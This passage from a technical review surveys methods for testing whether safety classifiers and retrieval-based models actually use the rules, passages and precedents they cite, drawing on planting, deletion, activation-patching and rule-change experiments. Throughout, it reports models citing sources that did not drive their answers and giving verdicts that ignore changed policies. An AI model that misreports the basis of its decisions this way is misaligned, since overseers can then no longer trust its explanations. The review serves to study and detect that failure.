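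The objection is a weak defence of the new citation in the Heath Ledger case. "Heath Ledger plays the" is an unfinished sentence at the end of a cartoon plot and doesn't name the film, while passage 1 supports the whole claim. The objection would be stronger if the four words contained the complete answer, such as a date or a length of time.

The objection is more serious when applied to the original answer. In the first run, the model may have read the answer in passage 1 and cited it faithfully. The second run had a different input, so the moved citation shows only that the model cited a passage for its matching words in that run. Wallat and colleagues concede that their test assumes the added text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer, and that checking this would require examining the model's internal states.

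The planting test is therefore best read as a measure of how easily matching words lead a model to cite a passage. If this happens often, a citation is poor evidence that the passage influenced the model, but the test can't identify which of the model's ordinary citations were post-rationalized.

We would learn more by combining planting with removal. In the Heath Ledger case, an engineer could delete passage 4 after the model has cited it. If the probability of "Heath Ledger" barely changes, the cited passage had little influence on the answer. The engineer could then delete passage 1 as well. If the model still answers "Heath Ledger" and no other passage names him, its memory was enough to produce the answer.

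### Removing the text that the model cites

Terrenzi, von Zastrow and Ayvaz (2026), in *Why Neighborhoods Matter*, tested citations by removing the cited material. Their system answers questions by exploring a knowledge graph, a network of related entities such as people, films and places. It visited about 12 entities per question, cited about two, and answered 19 of 25 questions correctly. When the team deleted the cited entities, it answered nine correctly. When they instead deleted an equally large random set of uncited entities, it answered 21 correctly.

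The cited entities clearly mattered to the answers, but 25 questions is a small sample. Terrenzi and colleagues had first excluded five questions that the model could answer without any sources. Excluding them makes sense for studying how the system uses the graph, but it removes the questions where post-rationalization is most likely.

The citations were also incomplete. One version of the system had to submit and validate its evidence before it could answer. It answered 20 questions correctly with the full graph but only 7 when the graph contained only the entities it had cited. Much of the information it needed was in entities it had not cited, or in the connections between them. An auditor who wants to know what influenced such a system needs a record of everything it looked up.

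*Rational Synthesizers or Heuristic Followers?* (Naphade, 2026) used yes-or-no questions, which are closer to safety labels. Llama-3.1-70B saw about nine documents per question and had to name the one whose removal would change its decision most. Naphade then removed the documents one at a time to check its answer. The model named the right document for 26% of 200 questions, compared with about 11% expected from random guessing.

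However, the documents hardly affected this model's decisions, shifting its probability of "yes" by less than one percentage point on average. The "most influential" document may often have had only slightly more influence than the others, so naming another one was a minor mistake. A fairer test would use only questions where removing some document changes the answer.

In Jain and Vedam's tests, removing documents one at a time also missed some of their influence. Removing two supporting passages together did far more damage than removing either one alone. When they added a second copy of a passage, the answer usually stayed the same, but the model's stated confidence could change, which a test that looked only at the answer would miss.

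### Swapping internal signals between two runs

Like other language models, Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct processes text in layers, and each layer computes a list of numbers, called activations, for every token. In activation patching, researchers copy some activations from one run into another and measure how the output changes. If copying the activations for one word changes the output, those activations carry information that affects it.

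van Dort and Heuss used this method to study when the model adds a citation. They ran each question twice, once with a relevant document and once with an unrelated sentence of the same form. For the capital of Uganda, the relevant document was "Kampala is the capital of Uganda." The instructions told the model to cite the document only if it had used it, and otherwise to answer from its own knowledge.

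After writing "Kampala", the model can open a citation with a square bracket or end the sentence with a full stop. Let *D* be the model's raw score for the bracket minus its raw score for the full stop. These raw scores are called logits, and *D* equals the logarithm of the ratio between the two tokens' probabilities. The effect of copying activations into the run with the unrelated document is

score = (*D*<sub>patched</sub> − *D*<sub>unrelated</sub>) / (*D*<sub>relevant</sub> − *D*<sub>unrelated</sub>)

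Suppose *D* is 4 with the relevant document and −2 with the unrelated one, and copying one activation from the first run into the second raises *D* to 1. The score is (1 + 2) / (4 + 2) = 0.5, so the copied activation restored half of the preference for citing. Copying activations from the unrelated run into the relevant one shows which activations the model needs in order to cite.

The strongest clue came from swapping activations between the two runs at the word "Uganda" in the question. The question is the same in both runs, yet this swap was enough to restore or break the citing behaviour. The activations at that word seem to encode that the name has already appeared in the document, and later layers combine this information with other signals. Corrupting a single component in layer 15 removed more than 60% of the citing behaviour, but restoring any single component usually recovered only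 10% to 30%, so the model apparently cites only when several conditions hold at once.

This fits the idea that the model cites by matching names, but the experiment can't fully separate name matching from recognising a relevant document, because the unrelated sentence contained neither the name nor the answer. Testing a document such as "Entebbe is a city in Uganda", which contains the name but not the capital, would help. If the same activations made the model cite that document for "Kampala", the case for name matching would be much stronger. Van Dort and Heuss also did not trace the parts of the model that produce the answer, so they can't say how far answering and citing overlap.

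They did find parts of the model that control citing. Multiplying the output of selected components by 1.2 restored more than 90% of missing citations on simple questions. Multiplying the output of another selection by 0.6 removed nine of 13 citations of irrelevant documents, but slightly reduced the number of correct answers. On HotpotQA, a set of harder questions that each require several documents, amplification raised the share of answers that cited exactly the right documents from 0.1% to only 2.4%.

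Across the full set of simple questions, amplifying the components produced more correct citations and slightly more spurious ones, and suppressing them reduced both. These interventions can adjust how readily a model cites, but they don't make the citation depend on the document the model used. The evidence comes from one small model, and most of it from simple factual questions.

### Reading signs of a bad citation from inside the model

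An operator would need fewer repeat runs if internal signals could reveal a bad citation as the model writes it. *FACTUM* (Dassen, Kotula and colleagues, 2026) presents a detector designed to do this for two small Llama models that write long reports. It uses signals from attention, which brings in information from the documents, and from feed-forward layers, which are thought to supply much of the information a model learned in training.

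The best version ranks a random unsupported citation as more suspicious than a random supported one about 74% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. On the larger of the two models, it caught 69% of the unsupported citations, but two out of three flags were false alarms. This is accurate enough to help choose which citations to check first, but not to reject citations automatically.

The detector was trained on another language model's labels for whether each cited document supported the claim, so it tests for support, not for whether the document influenced the answer. A post-rationalized citation would count as good if the document happened to support the claim.

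Supported citations came with stronger signals from the feed-forward layers, which complicates the contrast between answering from memory and answering from a document. Dassen and colleagues suggest that the model's memory agreed with the text it was given. A classifier could likewise have learned in training that threats are unsafe and still rely on rule 4.2, so evidence that it used memory doesn't show that the rule had no influence.

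The pattern also changed with model size. In the smaller model, the contributions of attention and the feed-forward layers pointed in similar directions when a citation was supported. In the best detector for the larger model, these contributions were less similar for supported citations than for unsupported ones. An operator would therefore have to refit such a detector after changing models.

*Learning to Attribute with Attention* is closer to a test of influence because it removes parts of the input to learn how to interpret attention weights. Training requires many removals, but the method can then score new inputs without any. An operator could spot-check those scores by removing the text they refer to.

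Buchmann and Gurevych (2025), in *Citation Failure*, combine attention, the citations that the model writes, and a separate search for sources. They report substantial improvements, but they aim to cite all the evidence that supports a good answer rather than to identify the text the model used. Methods that use attention or other activations also need access to the model's internals, so they suit openly available models better than commercial ones that return only text.

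### Adapting the tests to safety labels

None of these experiments tested a safety classifier. The article about Ledger states the answer, so the model can copy it, but rule 4.2 forbids threats in general and doesn't mention the man's message, so the classifier has to apply the rule before it can give a label. Planting the word "unsafe" in another clause would therefore test very little.

An engineer could instead copy words from the post or the classifier's explanation into a policy clause, but the added words can change what the clause forbids. If someone appends "threats to burn down a house" to a clause on selling pets, the clause may cover the man's message, and citing it would be reasonable. The objection about the altered passage is therefore stronger here than in question answering.

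One solution is to add a sentence that repeats the words without forbidding anything relevant. For example, the pet clause could include "Sellers whose house has burned down may renew their licence late." If the classifier still labels the message unsafe but now cites the pet clause instead of rule 4.2, the matching words have changed its citation. The control should add a sentence of similar length about something else, such as sellers who have moved to another town.

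The test needs fewer changes for precedents and facts. For precedents, an engineer could add a phrase from the post to an unrelated past case with the same label, as long as the phrase doesn't make the two cases alike in substance. For facts, the test works much as it does in question answering, because an entry in a press register can contain the fact given in the explanation, such as a newspaper's closure.

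The name matching in Llama-3.1-8B may not carry over to safety classification either, because a post and the rule against it seldom share a name, although they may share words such as "threat" or "kill". Activation patching could test what causes the classifier to cite a rule. An engineer would run the post once with rule 4.2 and once with an unrelated clause in its place, then copy activations from the first run into the second. They would measure the probability of "unsafe" relative to "safe", and of "4.2" relative to another rule number. If the same activations restored both, the label and the citation would probably depend on the same use of the rule. If different activations restored them, the classifier might be producing the label and the citation by different processes.

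If a classifier writes its reasons before its label, an engineer testing a citation has to remove the cited rule and let the classifier write its reasons again. Cohen-Wang and colleagues give the example of a response that states that a man was born in 1990 and then that he is 34. The age follows from the model's own earlier sentence, so removing the document that gave the birth year may hardly affect it. Similarly, if a classifier has already written "rule 4.2 forbids this threat", removing rule 4.2 and recalculating only the label will make the rule look unimportant.

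A classifier that based its label on the word "burn" and then reliably cited the best-fitting clause would also pass the planting test, even though changing rule 4.2 would not change the label.

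## Testing whether the label follows the cited rule

In a rule-change test, an engineer keeps the post the same, changes the policy so that the correct label changes, and checks whether the classifier's label changes to match. A classifier that reacts to the word "burn" and then cites the best-fitting clause should fail this test.

### Deleting the exemption for news quotations

Suppose rule 4.2 covers any post that contains a threat, whoever made it. The newspaper's post is then safe only because rule 4.3 exempts quotation in news reporting, and deleting rule 4.3 makes "unsafe" the correct label. Running the classifier with and without rule 4.3 can produce four results:

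| With rule 4.3 | Without rule 4.3 | Likely explanation |
|---|---|---|
| Safe | Unsafe | The classifier applied both rules. |
| Unsafe | Unsafe | It reacted to the quoted words, or it applied rule 4.2 and overlooked rule 4.3. |
| Safe | Safe | It treats news reports as harmless, whatever the policy. |
| Unsafe | Safe | It misread the policy, or its labels are unstable. |

Only "safe" followed by "unsafe" is right both times. A classifier that answers "unsafe" twice gets one of the two labels right, so it's better to score the pair than the individual labels. Let *f*(*x*, *R*) be the classifier's label for content *x* under policy *R*. Let *R*′ be the changed policy, and let *y* and *y*′ be the correct labels before and after the change, with *y* ≠ *y*′. The classifier passes if

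*f*(*x*, *R*) = *y* and *f*(*x*, *R*′) = *y*′

A classifier that labels everything unsafe gets half of the individual labels right but passes no pairs. One that assigns labels by coin toss passes a quarter of the pairs.

Deleting a rule sometimes leaves the correct label unclear. If the engineer deletes rule 4.2, the correct label for the man's threat to the councillor becomes "safe" only if the policy allows everything it doesn't forbid. If the policy doesn't specify whether it does, a classifier could reasonably fall back on common sense and answer "unsafe". Replacing the rule with one that explicitly permits such threats makes "safe" the correct label. The training data for *SingGuard* include subtler edits, such as adding an exemption, changing what intent a rule requires, or changing which rule takes priority. The team works out the correct label again after each edit.

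Editing a rule in the library changes its embedding, so the search may return different rules. To test the model alone, the engineer should edit the rule after the search and leave the rest of the input unchanged. To test the whole system, she should edit the rule in the library and repeat the search.

### Ruling out other reasons for a change

A label can change for reasons that have nothing to do with what the rule means. Three controls help to detect this:

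- **Paraphrase.** Reword rule 4.3 without changing its meaning. The label should stay the same.
- **Placeholder.** Put an irrelevant clause, for example about changing a username, where rule 4.3 was. The correct label is "unsafe", as it is after deletion. If the label changes after deletion but not with the placeholder, the classifier may have reacted to the shorter list of rules.
- **Repeated sampling.** Run the unedited input several times. Any changes show how unstable the label is without an edit.

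Suppose a classifier labels 100 news quotations safe. Deleting rule 4.3 changes 60 of the labels to "unsafe", and paraphrasing it changes 15. The meaning of the rule then accounts for roughly 45 of the 60 changes.

The order of the rules can also affect the label. When Li and colleagues shuffled the rules in GuardSet-X, Qwen3-4B gave consistent labels about 80% of the time, or 89% when it reasoned in writing first, and DynaGuard-8B's accuracy fell from 81.7% to 74.2%. Deleting a rule moves the later ones up the list, so some label changes after a deletion may come from their new positions.

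### When the label should stay the same

An unchanged label may be correct, because if the platform deletes rule 4.2 but another rule forbids intimidating public officials, the man's message to the councillor is still unsafe. The original citation of rule 4.2 may also have been faithful, since Wallat and colleagues' condition allows a model to reach the same statement from other evidence. The engineer should therefore check the new citation as well as the label. If the classifier now cites the rule on intimidation, she can delete both rules and run it again.

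Two versions of a rule can also imply the same label for a post. If a ban on frightening messages replaces the ban on threats, the man's message is still unsafe, so a classifier would give it the same label whether or not it used the new rule. The edit may also have shifted the log-odds without changing the label.

Only pairs whose correct labels differ can settle whether the label follows the rule. Even then, the choice of posts and policies can give the answer away. If threats are unsafe in most of the test cases, a classifier can score well by recognising threats. Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?*, avoid this by crossing two rules with two scenarios. A version for moderation could use one policy that forbids threats but allows people to publish home addresses, and another that does the opposite:

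| Post | Policy A forbids only threats | Policy B forbids only publishing addresses |
|---|---|---|
| A threat | Unsafe | Safe |
| A home address | Safe | Unsafe |

In this kind of test, the correct label depends on both the post and the policy, so someone who sees only one of them can do no better than guess. None of the fast detectors in the study passed such a test, but step-by-step reasoning did. The cases covered data protection, healthcare, finance and platform policy.

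The same study tested LPG, the guardrail model by Li and colleagues that answers "unsafe, policy n". LPG identified the right clause 91% to 95% of the time, but its verdicts barely changed when the researchers replaced that clause with a version that permitted the conduct. An auditor who checked only whether LPG named the right clause would have missed this problem.

### Accurate verdicts with the rule removed

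In *Verdict Without the Rule*, the same team (Sadhu, Sengupta and colleagues, 2026) looked at general-purpose models in more detail, using 3,946 cases from OmniCompliance-100K, a collection based on regulatory enforcement. The cases cover 20 areas, including European data protection law, American health privacy law and Reddit's rules. In most areas, about half the cases comply with the rule and half violate it.

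Five models had to answer "compliant" or "non-compliant". The team kept each case fixed and changed its rule in three ways:

- It deleted the rule.
- It swapped the rule for the most common rule from another area.
- It negated the rule by changing "must" to "must not" and "shall" to "shall not". It skipped rules that contained neither word.

For a document *d*, a rule *R* and its altered version *R*<sub>τ</sub>, the sensitivity score OCS is

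OCS<sub>τ</sub> = 1 if *V*(*d*, *R*) ≠ *V*(*d*, *R*<sub>τ</sub>), and 0 otherwise

where *V* is the model's verdict. The overall score is the average over cases and types of change, so 0.08 means that the verdict changed 8% of the time. If a model's second verdict had nothing to do with its first, and it gave both answers equally often, the score would be about 0.5.

| Model | Accuracy with the rule | Accuracy without it | Changed after deletion | Changed after swap | Changed after negation | Overall score |
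|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 90.3% | 90.7% | 5.2% | 11.8% | 13.5% | 0.094 |
| Mistral-7B | 90.3% | 91.6% | 7.6% | 10.3% | 6.5% | 0.089 |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 90.9% | 87.5% | 6.1% | 9.5% | 8.4% | 0.081 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 91.9% | 91.4% | 6.4% | 7.9% | 6.0% | 0.070 |
| Llama-Guard-3-8B | 51.1% | 50.0% | 1.4% | 1.5% | 0.9% | 0.013 |

The general-purpose models were correct in about nine out of ten cases with the rule and almost as often without it, so high accuracy on these cases is poor evidence that a model applied the rule.

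The models seldom needed the rules here, so the low scores after deletion don't show that they ignore rules when they need them. *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* reports that a simple word-counting model, without seeing the policy, ranked a compliant OmniCompliance case and a violating one in the right order about 90% of the time. It did so even after the researchers removed the field stating the outcome, so most of the answers can be predicted from the wording of the cases. Also, when the prompt asks whether a case complies with "the stated rule" but states no rule, there is no correct answer to compare with the model's.

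Swapping the cited rule for an unrelated one is more informative. If a case counts as compliant when the rule doesn't apply to it, a data-protection violation would become compliant under a rule about Reddit posts, while a compliant case would stay compliant. A model that followed the new rule should therefore change its verdict in roughly half the cases, but the general-purpose models did so in only 8% to 12%.

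Negating a rule should reverse the correct verdict even more often, since a company that kept data for too long violates "must delete" but not "must not delete". The verdicts changed in only 6% to 14% of cases, but the prompt contained only the first 300 characters of each rule, so it left out some of the negated words. A model might also treat a rule that forbids deleting personal data as a misprint. The score doesn't account for either problem, because it counts changes without checking which verdict the altered rule requires.

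The team also examined the cases that a model got right with the rule and wrong without it. Each general-purpose model had between 94 and 187 such cases, and swapping the rule changed 73% to 78% of these verdicts. The team concludes in the abstract that models track the rule closely here, but the evidence for this is weak. The team selected cases in which the model had already changed its verdict once, so the sample probably favours cases where its verdict was unstable. If the verdicts before and after the swap had been unrelated, with the same mix of answers, about 67% to 72% would still have differed, and only one of the four models clearly exceeded the rate expected for it on that basis. Only six cases met the condition for all four models, so whether a case qualified seems to depend more on the model than on the case.

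Llama-Guard-3-8B scored 0.013 because it answered "compliant" 98.5% of the time, so its verdicts had little room to change. The model was trained to apply 14 fixed safety categories, and the team put a regulatory rule where those categories normally go. This is a good reason not to use it for regulatory compliance, but it shows little about guardrail models built to read custom policies.

The score also depends on the task. Llama-3.3-70B scored 0.318 with 78.6% accuracy on ContractNLI, which required it to compare statements with contracts. On selected tasks from LegalBench, a set of legal reasoning tests, it scored 0.255, but its accuracy was no better than chance. A platform should therefore run the test on its own rules and posts, as the team recommends.

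### Safety labels under changed policies

Labels followed the rules far more often in Li and colleagues' deletion test (36% to 82%), where the correct label changed every time. Without a policy, the models mostly answered "safe", and accuracy fell by 12 to 20 percentage points.

Training data may help explain why DynaGuard-8B was at the bottom of that range. On DynaBench, the test set published with DynaGuard, the word-counting approach scored 0.982 out of 1 without seeing the policy. If word counts also predict the labels in DynaGuard's training examples, the model could have learned to label content without relying much on the rules.

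Willats and colleagues also tested a rule change when they edited the list of protected groups, and the labels nearly always changed to match. Their test sentences were short and differed mainly in the group they mentioned. *PolicyShiftGuard* (Song, Xu and colleagues, 2026) presents a harder test, a benchmark of 2,000 decisions about 265 images, almost all of which are safe under some policies and unsafe under others. For example, a policy for medical education might allow nudity in a medical context, while a family policy forbids it everywhere.

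Each prompt contains seven policies, one for each type of risk, and the image is unsafe if any of them forbids it. Models described the images, and a program then applied each policy to the descriptions to produce the correct labels. A model earns credit on the benchmark's policy-shift score only when it correctly handles a change of policy for the same image.

| Model | F1 | Policy-shift score |
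|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Flash | 70.6 | 50.6 |
| GPT-5.4 | 57.8 | 45.5 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, reasoning first | 52.4 | 29.8 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 39.8 | 18.8 |
| Qwen3.5-35B, answering directly | 48.1 | 18.6 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-7B | 57.9 | 10.5 |
| GuardReasoner-VL-3B | 59.2 | 3.2 |
| Llama Guard 4 | 19.6 | 1.6 |

GuardReasoner-VL-3B, a specialised guardrail model, has a higher F1 than GPT-5.4 but almost never adjusts correctly to a new policy. If half the items are unsafe, a model can reach an F1 of about 67 by flagging everything, so F1 alone is weak evidence that a model read the policy. Human reviewers labelled 88% to 90% of the individual items correctly, which suggests that most of the policies are clear enough to apply. The models tested are not the newest, and the team that built the benchmark also built a competing guardrail.

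This is some of the most relevant evidence for moderation because the content stays fixed while the correct label changes. It doesn't test citations, though, and the models receive the policies directly instead of retrieving them.

### Naming the legal authority

A model may cite the right rule without basing its decision on it. Sadhu, Arora and Seth (2026), in *Cited but Not Consulted*, looked for this in legal decisions. They told seven openly available models, with 8 to 70 billion parameters, to reason in writing and name the authority they relied on. The models named the correct authority in 66.7% to 100% of outputs.

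The team then changed the authority and ran the models again. What it changed differed between the four sets of cases:

- **ECHR.** The model reads the facts of a case from the European Court of Human Rights and decides whether the state violated a particular article. The team replaced Article 8, on private life, with Article 3, on torture. It also tried a second pair of articles.
- **SCOTUS.** The model decides whether an opinion of the US Supreme Court belongs to a particular area of law. The team replaced criminal procedure with economic activity, and tried a second pair here too.
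- **ContractNLI.** The model decides whether a confidentiality agreement contains a particular obligation, and the team replaced that obligation with another.
- **CaseHOLD.** The model chooses which of five legal holdings fits an excerpt from a US court decision. The team replaced the name of the cited precedent with "Doe v. Roe".

The verdict changed in 30.0% to 76.7% of ECHR and SCOTUS cases, 43.3% to 50.0% of ContractNLI cases, and 0.0% to 21.7% of CaseHOLD cases. The paper concludes that naming an authority does not reliably show whether the verdict depends on it.

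Comparing these figures with the naming rates overstates the problem, because many of the verdicts should not have changed. For example, an applicant with no valid complaint under either article should lose both times. The verdict should change in a case where prison staff read a detainee's letters without permission, since that may violate Article 8 but not Article 3.

The team therefore ran a further test on pairs whose correct answers differ. The table shows how often the verdict changed in the original sample and in these decisive pairs. The ECHR and SCOTUS figures are for the first pair of authorities.

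| Model | ECHR, original | ECHR, decisive | SCOTUS, original | SCOTUS, decisive | ContractNLI, original | ContractNLI, decisive |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-8B | 33.3% | 48.1% | 43.3% | 33.3% | 43.3% | 66.7% |
| Qwen3-14B | 31.0% | 51.9% | 30.0% | 36.7% | 48.3% | 66.7% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 58.6% | 53.3% | 53.6% | 51.7% | 48.0% | 50.0% |
| Llama-3-8B | 40.7% | 21.4% | 33.3% | 46.7% | 50.0% | 63.6% |
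| Gemma-3-12B | 36.7% | 43.3% | 60.0% | 66.7% | 43.3% | 66.7% |

A model that always answered correctly would score 100% on the decisive pairs, and none comes close. When the correct answers differ, an unchanged verdict means that exactly one of the two answers is wrong, but it doesn't show whether the model ignored the cited article or misapplied it.

A rough calculation helps to separate ordinary errors from a failure to follow the cited rule. If a model answers each question correctly with probability *a*, and its errors are independent, its verdict should change in a share *a*<sup>2</sup> + (1 − *a*)<sup>2</sup> of the decisive pairs. Qwen3-8B was right on 76.7% of the original ContractNLI cases, which gives an expected 64%, and its verdict changed in 66.7% of the decisive pairs, so ordinary errors are enough to explain that result. On ECHR, its accuracy of 88.9% gives an expected 80%,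 but its verdict changed in only 48.1% of the pairs. Its answers there seem to have depended more on the facts than on the article in the question. However, the accuracy figures come from the original samples, and the decisive cases may have been harder, which could also explain the gap.

The samples are also small. Each model saw about 30 cases per test, and only 10 to 12 of the ContractNLI pairs were decisive. For Qwen3-8B on the original ECHR sample, the 95% interval around 33.3% runs from 14.8% to 51.9%. Most of the differences between models could be due to chance.

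The figures are lowest on CaseHOLD, but they are the weakest evidence of unfaithful citation. The team changed only the precedent's name and left the surrounding legal text and the five possible answers unchanged, so the correct answer stayed the same. A perfect model would never have changed its choice, so Qwen3-8B's 0.0% may be the correct result.

In the controls on the ECHR cases, rewording the question changed 13.8% to 23.3% of verdicts. Substituting a different article changed 31.0% to 58.6%, so instability explains only part of those changes. A placeholder article with no legal standing changed 10.0% to 51.7%, and for both Qwen models it changed more verdicts than the real substitute did. The placeholder results are hard to interpret because the court had found a violation in half of the original cases, and nobody can violate an article that doesn't exist. A model that applied this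 correctly would change its verdict in about half the cases.

The naming rates don't predict how accurately a safety classifier would cite its policy either. In ECHR, SCOTUS and ContractNLI, the question included the authority, so naming it required little more than repeating it. A retrieval-augmented classifier has to pick the relevant rule from several retrieved ones.

### Reasoning about the rule before deciding

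Written reasoning often makes labels follow rules more closely. It helped Qwen3-4B in Li and colleagues' deletion test and raised Qwen3.5-35B's policy-shift score from 18.6 to 29.8. But GuardReasoner-VL-3B also writes out its reasoning and scored only 3.2, so reasoning doesn't help much if the model doesn't apply it to the current policy.

Asking a model to quote the rule may not be enough to make its label follow the rule. *Verdict Without the Rule* tested models that were told to copy the most relevant clause before giving a verdict. Accuracy did not significantly improve for any model, and on the cases where Llama-3.3-70B's verdict had never changed, Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy fell by 2.8 percentage points. However, the models already got most of those cases right, so accuracy had little room to rise, and the paper did not measure whether the verdicts had become more sensitive to the rule.

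The order in which a model names a rule and reaches its decision doesn't show whether the rule guided the decision either. *Cited but Not Consulted* estimated the model's current decision from its internal signals at the end of each sentence. In the ECHR cases, the models never settled on a verdict before first naming the article. That doesn't necessarily mean the article guided the verdict, because the models usually repeated the article from the question in their opening sentence, before the first measurement. The paper acknowledges that its method could have missed an earlier decision.

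The same paper cites two 2026 findings on other kinds of reasoning. Somov and colleagues found that altering an intermediate step often leaves the prediction unchanged, and Scalena and colleagues found that text written after an answer has settled often has little effect on it. A rule that appears in the middle of a classifier's reasoning may therefore not have influenced the label.

### Changing facts and rules separately

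A classifier that fails a rule-change test may not have used the rule, or it may have missed a fact the rule depends on. Testing changes to the rule and changes to the fact can help to tell these apart. *TrustJev* (Xu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) does this for authorisation decisions, using a small model that chooses between fixed options. Its example is a company that automatically approves refunds of service fees up to $5 and sends larger ones for manual review.

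The team changes a fact by lowering the refund request from $200 to $3, which should change the decision from review to approval. It changes the rule by moving the same sentence between the policy and the outside evidence. A sentence that overrides the refund limit changes the correct decision if the administrator puts it in the policy, but not if a customer writes it in an email. The model has to get both versions of each pair right.

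The test set contains 512 groups of six related inputs. A program applies the authorisation rules to work out the correct answer for each input, so the correct effect of each edit is known. TrustJev got both answers right in 98.3% of the pairs in which a fact changed.

Removing different parts of the system caused different kinds of failure. Letting the part that scores the policy read the outside evidence lowered paired accuracy on the override sentences by 5.0 percentage points but barely affected accuracy on changed facts. Leaving out the training on when outside facts are needed lowered accuracy on changed facts by 4.0 points. An average over all the inputs would have hidden this difference. The high scores come from generated cases with clear rules, similar to those used in training, so they are weak evidence of how well the system handles sarcasm or disputed news reports.

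The engineer could keep both rules and change the newspaper's post so that a private individual makes the threat instead of a newspaper quoting it. The correct label then changes from "safe" to "unsafe", as it does when she keeps the original post and deletes rule 4.3. A classifier that passes the first test but fails the second has probably learned to treat news reports as safe without relying on rule 4.3. A classifier that labels every version "unsafe" may be reacting to the threatening words, or applying rule 4.2 and overlooking the exemption. She can distinguish these by deleting rule 4.2 as well and stating that the policy allows threats. If the label is still "unsafe", the classifier isn't following either rule.

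## Testing what retrieved cases and unrelated documents do to the label

If a label doesn't depend on the cited rule, it may depend on other text in the classifier's input, such as past cases or background documents. These can change the label even when the citation names only a rule. An engineer can test for this by keeping the rules and the content being classified fixed while changing the rest of the retrieved text.

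### One refund request with three precedents

In *Precedent Labels and Facts Shift LLM Approval Decisions in Opposite Directions*, Yao, Yang and colleagues (2026) varied the facts and labels of precedents separately. Their study covers refunds, insurance claims and similar requests, not content moderation. A model read a policy, a request and three precedents, then answered APPROVE or DENY and gave a one-sentence reason citing the policy.

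In one example, a customer asked the online games shop Steam to refund a game because an update had removed its advertised co-op mode. The customer had bought the game nine days earlier and played it for three hours. The policy guarantees a refund if the customer requests it within 14 days of purchase and has played for less than two hours. Rule 2 lets customers submit other requests for review but doesn't guarantee a refund.

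The three precedents repeated the complaint about the co-op mode, but each had facts that called for refusal. One customer wanted a refund for in-game currency, which the policy excludes. Another had a ban that forfeits the right to a refund. The third had bought the game 200 days earlier and played it for 120 hours. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash decided the request six times in each condition:

| Precedents in the input | Approvals |
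|---|---|
| None | 1 of 6 |
| The three cases, labelled DENY | 0 of 6 |
| The same cases, labelled APPROVE | 6 of 6 |
| The same cases, without labels | 0 of 6 |

In one of the approvals, the model's reason mentioned "similar past cases" and cited rule 2. That citation would probably pass a check for support, because rule 2 lets the shop decide whether to give a refund. But since the rule allows either decision, it doesn't explain why the model approved the refund. A reviewer would have to open the precedents to find that all three labels were wrong.

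### Labels and facts push in opposite directions

Yao and colleagues repeated the experiment with 65 requests under nine policies, which they paraphrased from public ones such as Airbnb's refund policy and Apple's warranty. They chose close calls, which DeepSeek had approved in one, two or three of four trial decisions. For each request, they wrote three precedents with facts that called for approval and three with facts that called for denial. Each precedent copied the request but changed one to five details. The table shows how often DeepSeek approved the requests.

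| Label on all three precedents | Facts call for approval | Facts call for denial |
|---|---|---|
| APPROVE | 44.1% | 73.6% |
| None | 33.1% | 59.2% |
| DENY | 5.6% | 28.7% |

Switching the labels from DENY to APPROVE raised approval by an average of 41.7 points (38.5 in the left column and 44.9 in the right). The same switch raised it by 32.7 points in GPT-5.6 Luna. On a separate set of policies for invented organisations, the switch raised approval by 53.7 points in DeepSeek, 31.2 in Luna and 30.9 in Claude Haiku 5.5.

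The facts in the precedents had the opposite effect. Without labels, precedents that called for approval led DeepSeek to approve 26.2 points less often than precedents that called for denial, and Luna to approve 21.0 points less often. This may be because a customer who played for three hours looks worse next to three customers who played for less than two hours.

Replacing the precedents' facts and labels together would hide much of this. With correctly labelled precedents, DeepSeek approved in 44.1% of decisions when the precedents supported approval and 28.7% when they supported denial. The difference is only 15 points because the two effects partly cancel. Both rates are below the 55.1% DeepSeek approved without any precedents, so even correctly labelled precedents made it stricter.

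A safety classifier might make a similar comparison. A post about "paying the councillor a visit" could look harmless next to three explicit death threats, even though all three precedents are labelled "unsafe". This is only a guess, because the experiment didn't include safety labels.

Following a precedent's label can be reasonable where a rule leaves room for discretion, since similar customers should get similar answers. But the models were instructed to decide by the written criteria, and the labels had a large effect even when they contradicted the precedents' own facts.

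### Comparing the effect of the facts with human judgements

The facts of approvable precedents could usefully correct the model's decisions by helping it notice what a request lacks under the policy. If so, they should lower approval mainly for requests that deserve refusal. Three people judged 40 of the requests using the written policies and agreed on final answers: 19 approvals, 20 denials and one with too little information.

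On requests that people would approve, DeepSeek's approval rate was 24.6 percentage points lower with approvable facts than with deniable ones. On requests that people would deny, it was 23.3 points lower. The precedents therefore moved some decisions away from the human answer. With so few requests, the true effect could be much larger in one group than in the other.

Yao and colleagues give two possible explanations, which the experiment can't distinguish. The model may infer what the request lacks by comparing it with the precedents, whether or not the missing detail matters under the rules. Or strong cases may raise the model's standard for approval.

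### When the precedents come from another request

The label effect depended heavily on how closely the precedents matched the request. In a new run, switching the precedents' labels raised DeepSeek's approval rate by 42.7 points when the precedents were near-copies of the request, and by 9.0 points (95% interval 0.0 to 16.5) when they were written for another request under the same policy. The effect of the facts was 29.0 points with near-copies and 22.3 with the other precedents, a difference that could be due to chance.

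These figures don't predict the effect of precedents in an ordinary stream of refund requests. On 72 cases outside the selected close calls, mostly ones that DeepSeek had always approved or always denied, switching the labels raised approval by 4.0 points. But the precedents for those cases came from other requests, so we don't know how near-copies would have affected approval.

Near-copies can also change decisions that otherwise seem settled. Without precedents, Luna decided 45 of the 65 requests the same way in all six runs, but switching the labels on near-copies raised its approval rate on those 45 requests by 27.2 points. A search for the most similar cases will find near-copies whenever the library contains them. Moderation libraries may contain many, because people repost the same abuse with small changes.

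### Re-deciding stored cases before use

One defence against wrong labels is to have a model relabel each retrieved case from its facts, without seeing the stored label, and show the new label instead. Yao and colleagues tested this with a library of 468 cases under invented policies and reversed up to half of the labels. DeepSeek then decided 34 borderline cases, each with three library cases retrieved by keyword search.

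The researchers had planned to reduce the shift caused by the shown labels by at least 70% when a random quarter of the library's labels were wrong. The four versions of the check reduced it by an estimated 31% to 50%, and none of the reductions was statistically reliable. The planned measure also included shifts caused by the checking model's own mistakes.

A further, unplanned analysis measured only how far decisions moved toward the reversed labels, compared with decisions from a clean library. The "targeted" column shows the results when the reversed labels were on the cases the search ranked highest.

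| What DeepSeek saw | Shift with 25% wrong at random | Shift with 25% wrong, targeted |
|---|---|---|
| Stored labels | 18.3 points | 40.2 points |
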